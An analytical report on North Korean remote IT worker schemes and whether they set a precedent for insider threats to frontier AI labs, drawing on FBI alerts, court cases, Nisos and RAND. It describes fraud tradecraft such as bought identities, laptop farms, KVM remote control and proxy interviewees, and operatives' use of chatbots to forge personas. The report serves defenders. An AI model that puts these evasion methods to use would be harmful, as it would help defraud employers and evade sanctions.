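# North Korean remote IT worker schemes as a precedent for insider risk at AI labs

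## How North Koreans obtain remote jobs under false identities

North Korean IT worker schemes are a form of employment fraud in which North Koreans, acting on behalf of the state, take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities and pass most of their earnings to the state. US agencies call these people "IT workers"; they are also called operatives. People concerned with the security of AI companies study the schemes because a state has repeatedly, over years, gotten its own nationals hired by Western technology firms. Frontier AI labs, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train the most capable AI models, also hire software engineers and have things a state might want.

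Model weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training; whoever copies them can run the model. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper to train. Insider risk is the risk that someone with authorised access to an organisation harms it. A false-identity hire is an insider who got the job by posing as someone else, as in the North Korean schemes. A recruited insider is an employee with a real identity whom an outside party bribes, coerces or persuades to act for it. The research organisation RAND uses the term "candidate placement" for cases in which an outside party trains its own agent to win a sensitive job at a target organisation.

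Operatives hide their nationality because of sanctions. A 2017 UN Security Council resolution required member states to send home, by December 2019, North Koreans earning income on their territory. The law firm Baker McKenzie warns that companies that employ them, even unwittingly, may face liability. In CSIS's *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion*, two South Korean researchers date the first fraudulent profiles on freelance platforms to around 2017. The spread of remote work during the Covid-19 pandemic then made it possible for the same people to get jobs at US companies.

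The operatives work in teams, most of them in China, North Korea or Russia. Each team's manager makes sure its members have identity documents and payment accounts, and is responsible for meeting a quota of at least $10,000 a month per operative, according to *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), a report by MSMT, an eleven-country sanctions monitoring group.

### One job, from identity to salary

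The operative first needs an identity that will pass a background check, usually that of a real person. The security company Nisos investigated one cell, or working group, whose members bought identity packages and accounts from brokers for $20 to $200 an item. Nisos' *People, Process, Personas* reports that they checked the details against public records and altered the photographs on driving licences to match whoever would appear at the interview. The email address and LinkedIn profile were usually new, which is a weakness because an engineer with ten years' experience normally has older traces online. Some operatives avoid this problem by paying facilitators, people outside North Korea who help them get or keep jobs, for the use of networking accounts with years of genuine history, according to the FBI's alert of 13 October, *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening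 Recruitment* (2026).

The operative then applies for many jobs at once, tailoring a résumé to each advertisement. Team members can act as one another's references under their invented personas, as they did in the cell that Nisos studied. In the older interview method that the South Korean researchers describe, an accomplice appeared on camera, claimed to have technical trouble and moved the conversation to phone or chat, where the operative took over. Operatives also appear themselves and read out answers that an AI tool generates as the interviewer speaks, or they pay someone to do the interview for them.

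After making an offer, the company ships a laptop. A login from China would expose the operative, so the laptop goes to a facilitator in the country where the new employee supposedly lives. Facilitators keep these laptops online in homes or offices known as laptop farms, so the employer sees a company machine on a domestic connection. The operative controls the laptop from abroad, either with ordinary remote desktop software or through a small attached device that carries keyboard, video and mouse signals over the internet. Security software has more trouble detecting the device than remote desktop software because the device works from outside the laptop's operating system.

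In some of the jobs that Nisos traced, an American facilitator posed as the employee in meetings while the operative wrote the code, probably for half the pay each. Other operatives did both themselves, and others attended the meetings but gave the assignments to an outsider whom the cell called a "bidder". Each operative ran one to four personas. According to the FBI, most operatives must also record their screens to document their daily work. These recordings take company data out of the employer's control even when nobody intends to steal it.

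The salary often goes to a bank account in someone else's name, and the account holder keeps a fee and forwards the rest abroad, according to the *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers*, which the United States, Japan, South Korea and eight other governments issued on 31 July 2026. Part of the money then passes through cryptocurrency. *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*, a U.S. Treasury press release of March 2026, says the head of a Vietnamese company converted about $2.5 million into cryptocurrency for North Koreans between mid-2023 and mid-2025, some of it operatives' earnings. This step is the least understood. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) argues that the monitoring group collected many laundering techniques without showing how they connect into a network.

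The state bodies that run the teams include the ministry responsible for atomic energy and the department responsible for munitions. The FBI estimates that the government receives 85–90% of the revenue. MSMT reports one member state's account that operatives owe half their income to the organisation that runs them, then further cuts to the government, superiors and partners, and may keep as little as 5–10%. The two accounts agree that the operative keeps little, but differ on how much reaches the state, since some of the "partners" are presumably facilitators outside it.

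### What had changed by 2026

The alerts of July and October 2026 describe operatives relying more on other people. According to the July alert, proxies increasingly open accounts and attend interviews, and some meet the employer in person to build trust. The FBI adds that operatives pay Americans to appear on camera, take urine tests and submit fingerprints. Fingerprint checks and live video calls confirm that a real person is behind the application, so a facilitator can satisfy them.

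Operatives now also maintain more laptop farms, with fewer machines in each, so that the loss of one farm ends fewer jobs. This requires more hosts, and operatives look for them among people under financial stress. They post fake openings for simple freelance tasks, such as receiving laptops at home, and offer a cover story, for example, that the employer is a Chinese national who needs a temporary US presence or an Eastern European displaced by the war in Ukraine. Only some of the Americans who help know what they are part of. Operatives have threatened facilitators with violence to keep them involved.

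In some cases the North Korean operative does almost none of the work. The operative wins the job, then hires a freelancer, usually in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or a neighbouring country, to do the assignments for a fraction of the salary. Freelancers also send out applications in bulk and sit interviews. The employer may therefore never deal directly with a North Korean, and the FBI acknowledges that victims may find North Korean involvement hard to detect. The FBI suspects North Korea in such cases partly because, in its investigations, no other country has devoted state-level organisation to complex employment fraud of this kind. The FBI's alert gives no count of subcontracted jobs. The practice predates the alert, since the cell that Nisos studied was already using "bidders" in 2024 and 2025.

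### What AI tools do for operatives

AI companies can see part of this activity because operatives use their products. OpenAI's February 2025 case study *Deceptive Employment Scheme* describes accounts that generated résumés and cover letters for fictitious applicants, and created other personas to act as their references. The same people used ChatGPT to answer interview questions and, once they seemed to have a job, to write code and message colleagues. They also asked it for excuses for behavior such as avoiding video calls or logging in from the wrong country.

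By June 2025, OpenAI had described a second set of accounts whose users had begun to automate résumé writing from job descriptions and persona profiles. It distinguished core operators, who ran the applications and drafted advertisements to recruit helpers, from probable contractors, who filled in application forms and asked about their pay. Some of the contractors seemed to be in Africa. OpenAI could not determine the location or nationality of any of these people, but linked them to North Korea because their behavior matched that of operatives described in earlier public reports.

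Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) concludes that the operatives using the company's model, Claude, did not appear able to write code, fix errors or communicate professionally without Claude, yet held engineering jobs and satisfied their employers. About 80% of their use appeared to be for jobs they already held. By type of task, 61% was front-end development (the parts of a website or app that users see), 26% general programming, 10% interview preparation and 3% back-end development. The report's illustrative prompts include questions about how to check whether a programming language is installed and what a typed smiley means.

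If Anthropic is right, AI has removed a limit on the schemes. North Korea used to give its operatives years of specialised training at a few universities, and could deploy only as many people as it trained. But operatives' prompts do not prove that they lack skills, because someone with several jobs has good reason to hand over easy tasks too. The accounts that Anthropic banned may also have belonged to the weaker members of their teams, since the eleven governments wrote a year later that operatives "often possess high-level skills".

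A team can also include members who have no technical skills. Hayden McKenzie, an independent researcher, talked their way into another cell's Slack workspaces. *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (McKenzie, 2026) describes how that cell divided its work between "callers", chosen for their spoken English, who took interviews and client meetings, and developers, who did the technical work. One new caller had no technical skills or interview experience, but within days she was meeting a client's chief executive. ChatGPT had written her persona's biography, including a timed five-minute introduction. The employment histories came from a fixed prompt that excluded US companies, so that a North American employer would struggle to check them. This is one researcher's account of one cell, but it shows how a team can pass an interview and deliver the work even if no member can do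 both.

### How much the schemes earn

The US Treasury puts the revenue at nearly $800 million for 2024. This is at the top of the range given by MSMT, whose members include the United States. MSMT estimates around $350–800 million for the same year, a modest decrease from 2023, and attributes the range to information from a member state. Neither Treasury nor MSMT explains how its figures were calculated.

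The same monitoring report estimates that in early 2025 there were 1,000 to 2,000 operatives abroad and 450 to 1,200 in North Korea, earning an average of about $10,000 a month. As a rough check, those figures imply total earnings of $174 million to $384 million a year, which only just reaches the bottom of the range. To bring in $800 million, 3,200 operatives would have to earn an average of $250,000 a year. Some earn up to $100,000 a month, and MSMT calls its headcount conservative; a UN panel estimated in 2023 that there were 3,000 to 10,000 operatives overseas. Still, $800 million is better read as an upper estimate than as a measured total.

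### The cell that applied to Nisos

Nisos has published the most detailed figures on the hiring stage, though it sells investigations of this kind to employers and so has an interest in the subject. *Exposing a Fraudulent DPRK Candidate* (2026) describes a person who applied to Nisos in June 2025 for a remote job as lead AI architect. The résumé repeated the wording of the job advertisement, and the email address was new. At a video interview on 24 June, the applicant kept looking away from the camera. The interviewers asked about a "Hurricane George" that had supposedly just struck Florida, where he claimed to live. There had been no such storm, but he said his home had seen only minor rain and wind.

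Nisos made the operative a sham job offer. *Hiring an Insider Threat…On Purpose* describes how the company shipped a laptop that its investigators could monitor and tracked it to a laptop farm in Florida. The laptop's camera showed what looked like a closet full of devices. *From Red Flags to Laptop Farms*, also by Nisos, reports that about 40 devices shared the network, 20 of them part of the farm, and that the personas behind them worked for several companies at the same time. When Nisos cancelled the job and asked for its laptop back, the operative gave yet another address.

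From there, the investigators traced the cell. It had an administrator, team leads and up to 22 operatives, who communicated in English on Discord and tracked their results on a dashboard. Nisos attributes the cell to the North Korean state with high confidence, but has only moderate confidence that some members were in North Korea, based on place names in their messages. The recorded activity runs from December 2024 to September 2025, so the cell had been operating for about six months before it approached Nisos.

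In that time the operatives sent at least 166,893 applications, which the report's summary overstates as "more than 170,000". They took part in more than 21,645 interviews, according to a Nisos press release (2026), and received at least 76 offers, some of which may never have turned into jobs. That is about one offer for every 2,200 applications or 285 interviews. On average, each operative sent about 7,600 applications in nine months, or 28 a day with no days off, and received an offer about every eleven weeks.

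More than 99.9% of the applications failed, but the method could still be profitable because the jobs had salaries of about $55,000 to $230,000 and an application takes almost no effort once software writes the résumé. Applying in such numbers also left little time to choose employers carefully. Over 70% of the positions the cell pursued were in software engineering, development and data, and it avoided cybersecurity roles, which might have exposed it. The application for an AI architect's job at a security company was probably one of a few dozen the operative sent that day.

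## What the criminal cases show about access, theft and extortion

Nisos' figures cover nothing after the job offer. Most of the evidence about what operatives do once hired comes from American criminal cases. In most of these cases the operatives collected wages, and in a few they also took code or cryptocurrency. In one case, someone abroad stole military technical data from a company that develops AI-powered equipment.

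### Enforcement since 2022

The FBI, the State Department and the Treasury issued their first joint advisory in May 2022. Early US guidance, as quoted in Help Net Security's *North Korean IT workers are extorting employers, FBI warns*, described operatives as "unlikely to be involved in malicious cyber activities themselves" but noted that some had given North Korean hackers practical help.

Investigators started by seizing about $1.5 million from one group of operatives in October 2022 and January 2023, and later seized 29 of its internet domains, according to the Justice Department's *Fourteen North Korean Nationals Indicted*. They began searching facilitators' homes in 2023. In December 2024 prosecutors charged fourteen North Koreans from the group whose money investigators had seized. In the five months to May 2026, courts sentenced eight Americans who had hosted laptop farms.

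The raids also suggest that laptop farms have become smaller. Agents took more than 90 laptops from a single Arizona home in 2023. The Justice Department reported that they found more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices at eight locations in October 2024, and about 137 laptops at 21 premises in June 2025. In September 2026 they seized 187 laptops and other devices from more than 40 homes in Texas, according to *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026). The average fell from about nine devices per address in 2024 to six or seven in 2025 and fewer than five in 2026. This fits the shift to smaller farms that the FBI described, but agents also searched suspected farms, some of which may have held no devices and so lowered the averages.

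### Wages

Christina Chapman of Arizona helped operatives get jobs at 309 US companies, including a top-five television network, an aerospace manufacturer and a Silicon Valley technology company, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). The scheme used 68 stolen identities. Chapman labelled each laptop at her home with the associated employer and identity, and shipped 49 devices abroad, some of them to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. The operatives targeted some companies deliberately and kept a collection of their job postings.

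Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang of New Jersey belonged to a scheme that used the identities of at least 80 Americans. Kejia Wang went to China twice in 2023 to meet people involved and supervised at least five facilitators, who together hosted hundreds of computers, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, ran a website where operatives could buy or rent identities. He managed as many as 871 identities, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*.

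The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* covers two smaller cases. Matthew Knoot hosted laptops in Nashville for an operative who posed as "Andrew M." Erick Prince used his own company to supply employers with "certified" IT workers who he knew were abroad and using false identities.

| Facilitator | Sentence | US employers | Revenue or wages | Employers' reported costs |
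|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman | 102 months (July 2025) | 309 | more than $17 million | not stated |
| Kejia Wang, Zhenxing Wang | 108 and 92 months (April 2026) | more than 100 | more than $5 million | at least $3 million |
| Oleksandr Didenko | 60 months (February 2026) | 40 | hundreds of thousands of dollars | not stated |
| Matthew Knoot | 18 months (May 2026) | at least 4 | more than $250,000 | more than $500,000 |
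| Erick Prince | 18 months (May 2026) | more than 64 | more than $943,000 | more than $1 million |

Revenue averaged about $55,000 per employer in Chapman's case and $15,000 in Prince's. Even the higher figure is only about a year's pay in the lowest-paid jobs that the Nisos cell pursued, so a typical placement probably lasted months. But the indictment of the fourteen North Koreans describes employers that kept operatives on for years and paid them hundreds of thousands of dollars.

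The two North Korean-controlled companies in that indictment employed at least 130 operatives and allegedly brought in at least $88 million in about six years. That is roughly $9,400 per operative per month, close to the monthly quota of $10,000. The companies held "socialism competitions" with prizes for the highest earners.

Discovering an operative is expensive even when nobody reports a theft. Knoot's victims spent about twice as much on auditing and repairing their systems as they had paid in salary, and the Justice Department describes no data theft in that case or in Prince's. The facilitators earned little by comparison. The Justice Department said in November 2025 that Alexander Travis, then an active-duty US Army soldier, received at least $51,397 from a scheme that collected about $1.28 million in salaries. One co-defendant earned about $3,450. Travis and another man also took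 drug tests for the operatives.

### Company data and extortion

The FBI's May 2024 warning to employers about the schemes did not mention extortion, but eight months later extortion was the main subject of its *North Korean IT Workers Conducting Data Extortion* (2025). After employers discovered them, operatives held stolen code and data for ransom, and in some instances published the code. They also copied companies' code repositories, which contain software and the record of changes to it, to personal accounts. The FBI noted that ordinary developers often do this too, which makes the copying hard to recognise as theft.

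As early as October 2023, the Justice Department said that some operatives had stolen information and kept access for later hacking and extortion, as Fortune (2023) reported. According to the December 2024 indictment, one operative published an employer's proprietary information after the employer refused to pay, causing hundreds of thousands of dollars in damage. In another case, which the security company Secureworks investigated in 2024, a contractor blackmailed the company that was trying to dismiss him, according to IBTimes UK's *US Company Accidentally Hires North Korean For Remote Work*.

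The timing makes sense, because an operative who has lost the job has no salary left to protect. The security company Sophos likewise considers salary the primary objective and extortion a secondary source of money. The FBI's October 2026 alert, quoted by Greig, says that paid facilitators have also made threats in person against companies that removed operatives' accounts.

KnowBe4, a Florida company that trains employees to recognise cyberattacks, disclosed in July 2024 that it had hired a North Korean operative as a software engineer for its internal AI team. The operative had used a stolen identity to pass four video interviews and a background check, and appears to have begun loading malware onto the company laptop soon after it arrived. KnowBe4's security staff isolated the machine the same evening, and the company said it had lost no data. The case shows that an operative can get hired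 at a security company, but the access ended too early to reveal what the malware was for.

How often operatives take data is harder to establish, because the FBI and Mandiant Consulting, Google's incident-response business, seem to disagree. The FBI stated in October 2026 that operatives "almost always exfiltrate data", since most must record their screens. Charles Carmakal, Mandiant Consulting's technology chief, has said that in most of its investigations the operative only does the job they were hired for.

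The FBI and Carmakal can both be right, because they are describing different acts. The FBI counts the screen recordings alone as exfiltrated data. Carmakal was describing whether operatives go on to misuse their access, for example by stealing files or demanding a ransom. An investigation can also miss the recordings. The FBI says operatives make them on their own devices, which may be several connections away from the employer's laptop, so the laptop may hold no trace of them.

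The harm from a screen recording depends on the job, because the recording captures only what the operative opens, such as source code, internal messages or a design document, and not a database that never appears on the screen. Neither the FBI nor Carmakal has quantified the claim, so the share of placements that end in deliberate theft is still unknown.

### Cryptocurrency

In the clearest case of operatives using a job to steal money, the Justice Department charged four North Koreans in June 2025 over thefts of cryptocurrency worth more than $900,000. In its summary, the department attributes the whole sum to a blockchain company in Atlanta, but in its detailed account it divides the sum between two employers, that company and a Serbian firm that issued virtual tokens.

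Kim Kwang Jin joined the Atlanta company in about December 2020 under a stolen identity. Jong Pong Ju joined the Serbian one in about May 2021 as "Bryan Cho", then recommended "Peter Xiao", another member of the team. Both men earned their employers' trust and were given projects with access to the companies' cryptocurrency. In February 2022 Jong took about $175,000. A month later Kim changed the source code of two smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency automatically, and took about $740,000. The team passed the money through Tornado Cash, a service that mixes different users' funds to hide their origin, and then into accounts opened with fraudulent Malaysian documents.

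These are allegations, and all four defendants were still at large when the charges were announced. If the allegations are accurate, one man worked for about nine months and the other for about fifteen before stealing anything, and neither needed to hack in because their employers had given them access.

Hackers have generally carried out North Korea's biggest cryptocurrency thefts. In a November 2025 announcement, the Justice Department treated such heists as a separate kind of scheme and attributed four thefts in 2023, together worth about $382 million, to a military hacking group. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea's TraderTraitor group (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). Binance's own investigation, which Futurism described in November, found months of preparation, including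 sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. No report so far places an operative on Binance's payroll, so the theft belongs with the hacking cases.

### Defence and government work

The case closest to AI is part of the Wang prosecution. Between about 19 January and 2 April 2024, a conspirator overseas gained remote access to a laptop and computer files belonging to a California defence contractor that "develops artificial intelligence-powered equipment and technologies". The files contained technical data, and some of what the conspirator stole was marked as controlled under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US rules that restrict exports of military technology and information about it. The Justice Department first gave this account in June 2025 and repeated it when it announced the Wangs' sentences in April 2026.

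The scheme reached export-controlled files, and the access lasted more than ten weeks. The department has not named the contractor or said how much data the conspirator took, what equipment it concerned or who received it. It does not mention model weights or training code. Under ITAR, "technical data" usually means information needed to design, build or operate military equipment. It is unclear whether that included AI software at this company.

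No court has tried the theft. The Wangs both pleaded guilty to conspiracies involving wire fraud and money laundering, and Kejia Wang also pleaded guilty to one involving identity theft. Neither pleaded guilty to an export offence. The other eight people indicted in the case remained at large in April 2026. The department calls the person who opened the files an "overseas co-conspirator" and does not state that person's nationality, although it presents the episode as an example of what IT workers in the scheme obtained.

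Operatives have had less success applying to the government directly. Those whom Chapman helped tried to get work at two federal agencies and mostly failed. Contractors offer another way in. Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong of Maryland received 15 months for a scheme in which a developer in Shenyang, China, worked under his name; it covered more than a dozen US companies, according to the Justice Department's *Maryland Man Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud*. The department reported that, according to the criminal complaint, the developer worked on a software project for the Federal Aviation Administration and his messages indicated that he was North Korean.

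In July 2026 Todd Hemmen, an FBI official, told a conference that the bureau had just found a North Korean working remotely for the federal government. He did not disclose the agency or the job. *북한인인 줄도 몰랐다"⋯美 연방정부까지 뚫은 北 IT 인력* (설, 2026) says the worker may have been a contractor, because direct employees go through extensive background checks. *ФБР стверджує, що північнокорейський віддалений ІТ-співробітник працював на урядове агентство США* (Сизов, 2026) notes that it is not known whether the worker took data or money.

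A facilitator with a security clearance can make the contractor route much easier. John Allen Kurrle Jr., a 62-year-old defence contractor, let others apply for jobs with his identity and top secret clearance. They sent at least 88 applications and received nine offers between June and October 2025 (Kapko, 2026, *Defense contractor pleads guilty to aiding North Korean remote worker scheme*). That is about one offer per ten applications, compared with one per 2,200 in the cell that Nisos studied. The two groups applied for different kinds of work, but a gap that large suggests that a real, cleared identity greatly helps operatives get offers.

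The conspirators had more trouble keeping jobs than getting them. The most lucrative job lasted about three weeks and paid $4,800. A company in Ventura, California, hired one of the conspirators as a software engineer for a generative AI project for part of the US military and shipped a laptop to Kurrle's home. On a video call to verify employment eligibility, the company noticed that the person on screen did not match Kurrle's age or appearance. It ended the employment after 32 paid hours of onboarding, before any work on the military contract. Kurrle pleaded guilty in October 2026 but says he did not know at the time that North Korea was involved.

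### What the record leaves out

The people sentenced in the cases above are facilitators. The North Koreans charged in the cryptocurrency case and alongside Prince are fugitives, so no trial has examined what they did with their access. Facilitators can testify about laptops and bank accounts, but many never knew what the operatives did on those laptops. So the court record has a lot of detail about how the money moved but little about what the operatives read or copied.

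Prosecutors also seldom name the victims. KnowBe4 is an exception because it published its own case. Without names, outsiders cannot ask a company what it lost or tell whether the same employer appears in several prosecutions, so adding up victims across cases could count some companies twice.

The number of undetected operatives is unknown. Carmakal said in April 2025 that hundreds of Fortune 500 companies had hired operatives (CyberScoop, 2025). In October 2026, the FBI warned that hundreds of fraudulent workers might still be inside American companies (95.5 WSB, *FBI seizes nearly 200 laptops in North Korean remote work scheme*, 2026). Fewer cases are public outside the United States. South Korean police disclosed their first suspected case of this kind only that same month (Park, *Suspected N. Korean IT worker found at S. Korean firm*, 2026).

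The criminal cases probably understate how often operatives quietly copy files. An employer that receives a ransom demand knows something is wrong, but it may never detect an operative who copies files and then resigns. Even a long-running operation can escape notice. Prosecutors say that Michael James Bostelle and Juan Cecilio Pena Carrillo, two Americans they charged in October 2026, had been hosting laptops since 2019.

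## Whether the cases are a precedent for frontier AI labs

Most known victims of the North Korean schemes are ordinary companies, so the cases' relevance to frontier AI labs has to be inferred. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) makes this inference when discussing how labs should vet their staff. It says that states are seeking US AI technology through insider recruitment and deceptive remote hiring, and gives as examples the North Korean operatives and a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets for China's benefit. It concludes that ordinary background and identity checks "may be insufficient to prevent infiltration by highly capable, state-aligned actors".

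North Korean operatives got past identity checks at hundreds of companies, which is strong evidence that the checks fail. But those companies included a television network and an aerospace manufacturer, so the cases are weak evidence that the operatives were after AI. The Google engineer did take AI technology, but he worked under his own name, so a better identity check would not have stopped him.

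*North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech* (Conant and Tilley, 2025), a study for the identity-security company Okta, argues that the jobs give North Korea a capability for intelligence gathering and disruption "should the DPRK regime decide to use it". *Lazarus Doesn't Need AGI*, a blog post by the security company Recorded Future, treats fraudulent hiring as one of three ways to reach restricted AI models, alongside misuse by contractors and attacks on suppliers. (Lazarus is a North Korean hacking group.) The post describes access to AI as "also a sanctions problem", because North Korea could use better models to steal more money for its weapons programmes.

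The cases are strongest as evidence that North Korea is capable of infiltrating a frontier lab. It already has thousands of operatives, as well as people who sell or lend them identities and others who host their laptops. A security company has hired North Korean operatives, and someone in one of the schemes accessed export-controlled files at a defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Frontier labs recruit from the same labour market as these employers. To target a lab, North Korea would mainly have to change where its operatives apply and what it asks them to do once hired.

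### Candidate placement and mass applications

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists candidate placement, in which a state trains its own agent to win a sensitive job, among the ways to steal a model. RAND considers this much more costly than bribing or threatening an existing employee, but more likely to produce reliable and extensive access. The state need not train an agent for one particular employer, since many organisations select on similar criteria. RAND's follow-up report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), keeps this assessment and calls the method "costly but highly effective".

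RAND's examples are Kim Philby, the British intelligence officer who spied for the Soviet Union; Marcus Klingberg, who passed Israeli weapons research to the Soviets; and Hanjuan Jin, a Motorola engineer accused of sending confidential material to China. All three used their real names, so they are more like the Google engineer than like a North Korean operative with a stolen driving licence.

For the 2024 report, RAND also asked experts how likely various attackers were to succeed with each method against an average technology company with basic security. Success meant getting closer to the model weights, which is harder than getting hired. The table gives RAND's estimates for its three most capable classes of attacker.

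| Method | About ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | About 100 people, one year, up to $10 million | About 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate placement | up to 20% | 40–60% | more than 80% |
| Bribes and cooperation | 60–80% | 60–80% | more than 80% |
| Vendors with access to information | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% |

These are rough averages of expert opinion, and the experts disagreed widely about methods that rely on people. Still, the cell that Nisos studied seems to contradict the first row. It had at most 22 operatives, close in size to the smallest group in the table, and received at least 76 job offers in nine months.

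The cell, however, was applying to thousands of employers at once, while RAND's figure is for a single attempt on a single target. At the cell's rate of one offer per 2,200 applications, 100 applications to one particular lab would have about a 4% chance of producing an offer, and 500 would have about a 20% chance. These estimates assume the lab is no harder to get into than the average employer on the cell's list. An offer might also be for a job without access to the model weights.

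Candidate placement starts from a chosen target, whereas mass application puts the operative at whichever employer makes an offer. The North Korean numbers therefore do not show that RAND overestimated the cost of getting an agent into a chosen team at a chosen lab.

The cases suggest that some of what a state would need to place an insider has become easy to obtain, such as identity documents, résumés and interview answers. A better identity also greatly improves the odds of being hired. The group using John Kurrle's name and security clearance received one offer per ten applications, and at that rate ten applications to one employer would have about a 65% chance of producing at least one offer. The rate would not carry over to an AI lab, because cleared workers are scarce and defence contractors need them. But a state that combined a good borrowed identity with a strong engineer, who would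 probably be the hardest part to obtain, would be doing something close to what RAND describes.

### Evidence that operatives apply to AI companies

Conant and Tilley have the broadest data, linking more than 130 identities used in the schemes to over 6,500 initial interviews at more than 5,000 companies up to mid-2025. They attributed identities to North Korea from technical indicators, behavior and employers' reports, but withheld part of their method to avoid alerting the operatives. Outsiders therefore cannot check how many of the identities belonged to ordinary job fraudsters, whom Conant and Tilley describe as similar on the surface. Okta, which published the study, also has a commercial interest in the threat because it sells identity checks.

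Interviews at AI companies, including businesses that merely add AI to existing products, have risen markedly since mid-2023, according to the study. Conant and Tilley think the operatives applied opportunistically as AI companies advertised more jobs, and say the rise appears proportional to demand for developers. The totals fit this explanation because 6,500 interviews at 5,000 companies is about 1.3 per company, and a state determined to enter a particular lab would presumably keep applying there. At most 10% of the candidates reached a follow-up interview.

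Amazon, which trains its own AI models, describes more deliberate targeting. Its chief security officer, Steve Schmidt, said the company had blocked more than 1,800 North Korean attempts to get IT jobs, and that operatives were pursuing generative AI and machine learning jobs for the salaries and the data such workers can access (Kell, 2025). According to Tom's Hardware's *Over 1,800 North Korean applicants flood Amazon*, the count began in April 2024 and attempts grew by 27% a quarter in 2025, a rate that would multiply them by 2.6 in a year. Some of that growth may come from better detection, since Amazon screens applications with an AI model and can only count the attempts it catches. ITPro reports that one applicant got through.

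At least one AI company, an unnamed San Francisco start-up, has hired a suspected operative. Its chief operating officer described the case to Korea JoongAng Daily for *Stolen IDs and laptop farms*. Several people had posed as the same applicant in different interviews, and nobody noticed because four different employees conducted them. A day after the new hire started, the company received an alert that his internet address matched a laptop farm in New Mexico, and it dismissed him that day. A man in Texas, whose identity the applicant had stolen, then called to ask why he had received a welcome package.

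The start-up's experience shows that an AI company can fail to notice that a candidate's face has changed between interviews. It is weaker evidence about frontier labs, which may have larger security teams and more demanding interviews. The hire also did not stay long enough to reveal what he wanted.

North Koreans have also used a frontier lab's name to lure job seekers. In November 2025 the security company Validin found a fake job portal whose listings included a product manager job related to Anthropic's Claude. Validin's *Inside DPRK's Fake Job Platform Targeting U.S. AI Talent* (2025) links the portal to Contagious Interview, an operation that compromises job seekers' computers. Applicants run whatever the interviewer sends because they believe it is part of a coding test. In CNN's *North Korean operatives running fake job portal targeting US AI firms* (2025), Validin's chief executive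 said he knew of no victims.

The portal was used to attack applicants rather than Anthropic's own recruitment, and it did not place anyone at the company. But someone who applies for a senior AI job may already have one at a competitor, and may be reluctant to report a suspicious interview because their current employer would learn of the job search. The portal is the clearest evidence of interest in people who work in AI, but it is a case of hacking rather than employment fraud.

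No confirmed case of an operative working at a frontier AI lab appears to be public. Gekker and colleagues do not cite one, though they had strong reason to. Few victims' names are public, however, so a case could exist without outsiders knowing.

### Reasons for caution

The ordinary North Korean operative wants a salary. Conant and Tilley call wages the primary objective, which fits Carmakal's experience at Mandiant. Most of the jobs are also poorly suited to stealing AI secrets. Operatives overwhelmingly seek remote software development work, such as building websites and apps, and half the organisations in Okta's data were outside the technology sector. A front-end developer at a frontier lab might work on the chat interface for years without needing to know how the lab trains its models.

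The best-documented theft from a frontier AI developer followed a different pattern from the North Korean cases. Linwei Ding, the Google engineer whom Gekker and colleagues mention, took thousands of pages of trade secrets, including designs for custom hardware and software used in advanced AI training. According to the US indictment, he uploaded proprietary information and left to start a technology company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the case to illustrate the risk from former employees. Google knew who he was, and his access came with his job. A lab that responded to the North Korean cases by checking identities more carefully would still be vulnerable to this kind of theft.

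Expert opinion also supports the case for a precedent. Twenty specialists at a RAND workshop on algorithmic insights in May 2025 considered threats that work through people the highest priority, but they stressed employees who accidentally reveal information in casual conversation or at conferences. Their view is only partly independent of the case for a precedent, because three of the RAND authors also worked on *AI Security Priorities*.

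### Could the state give operatives new tasks?

North Korean teams have monthly quotas, and an operative caught stealing loses a salary, so a team has good reason to leave an employer's secrets alone. But the teams answer to state bodies, which can easily give them new instructions. In the cryptocurrency case, two operatives allegedly worked for months before they stole from their employers. If the allegations are true, an operative can go from earning wages to stealing once there is something worth taking.

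Unlike stolen cryptocurrency, however, stolen AI secrets are not money. Recorded Future suggests that North Korea might want AI to make its existing hacking operations 20–30% more productive. The blog post cites the monitoring group MSMT's figure of $2.8 billion stolen from cryptocurrency companies between January 2024 and September 2025, or about $1.6 billion a year. If the amount stolen rose in proportion to productivity, the gain would be worth some $320–480 million a year. That is around the lower estimates of what all the operatives earn together, so it would justify giving up a few of their salaries.

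But North Korea could get most of this gain without stealing from a lab. Its operatives already use Claude and ChatGPT through ordinary accounts. Theft becomes more attractive when a lab restricts access to a model. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Mythos only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. Even then, North Korea would need only a way to use the model, and Recorded Future notes that any model of comparable ability would do.

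Conant and Tilley expect North Korea's espionage and ransomware units to see the hiring schemes as a way to carry out targeted theft, and report early signs of this. Those signs involve data theft and extortion in general, so targeted theft from AI labs remains a prediction. The wage motive could still lead operatives to labs, because AI jobs pay well. An operative could apply purely for the salary, and the state could later ask for more than wages.

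### Contractors and suppliers as another way in

A lab's contractors may be a weaker point than its own recruiters. According to Recorded Future, a group gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for a third-party contractor, and the group guessed the model's online address from how Anthropic had named earlier models. They appear to have been hobbyists, with no known link to North Korea. They did not need false identities, because the contractor's employee had genuine credentials.

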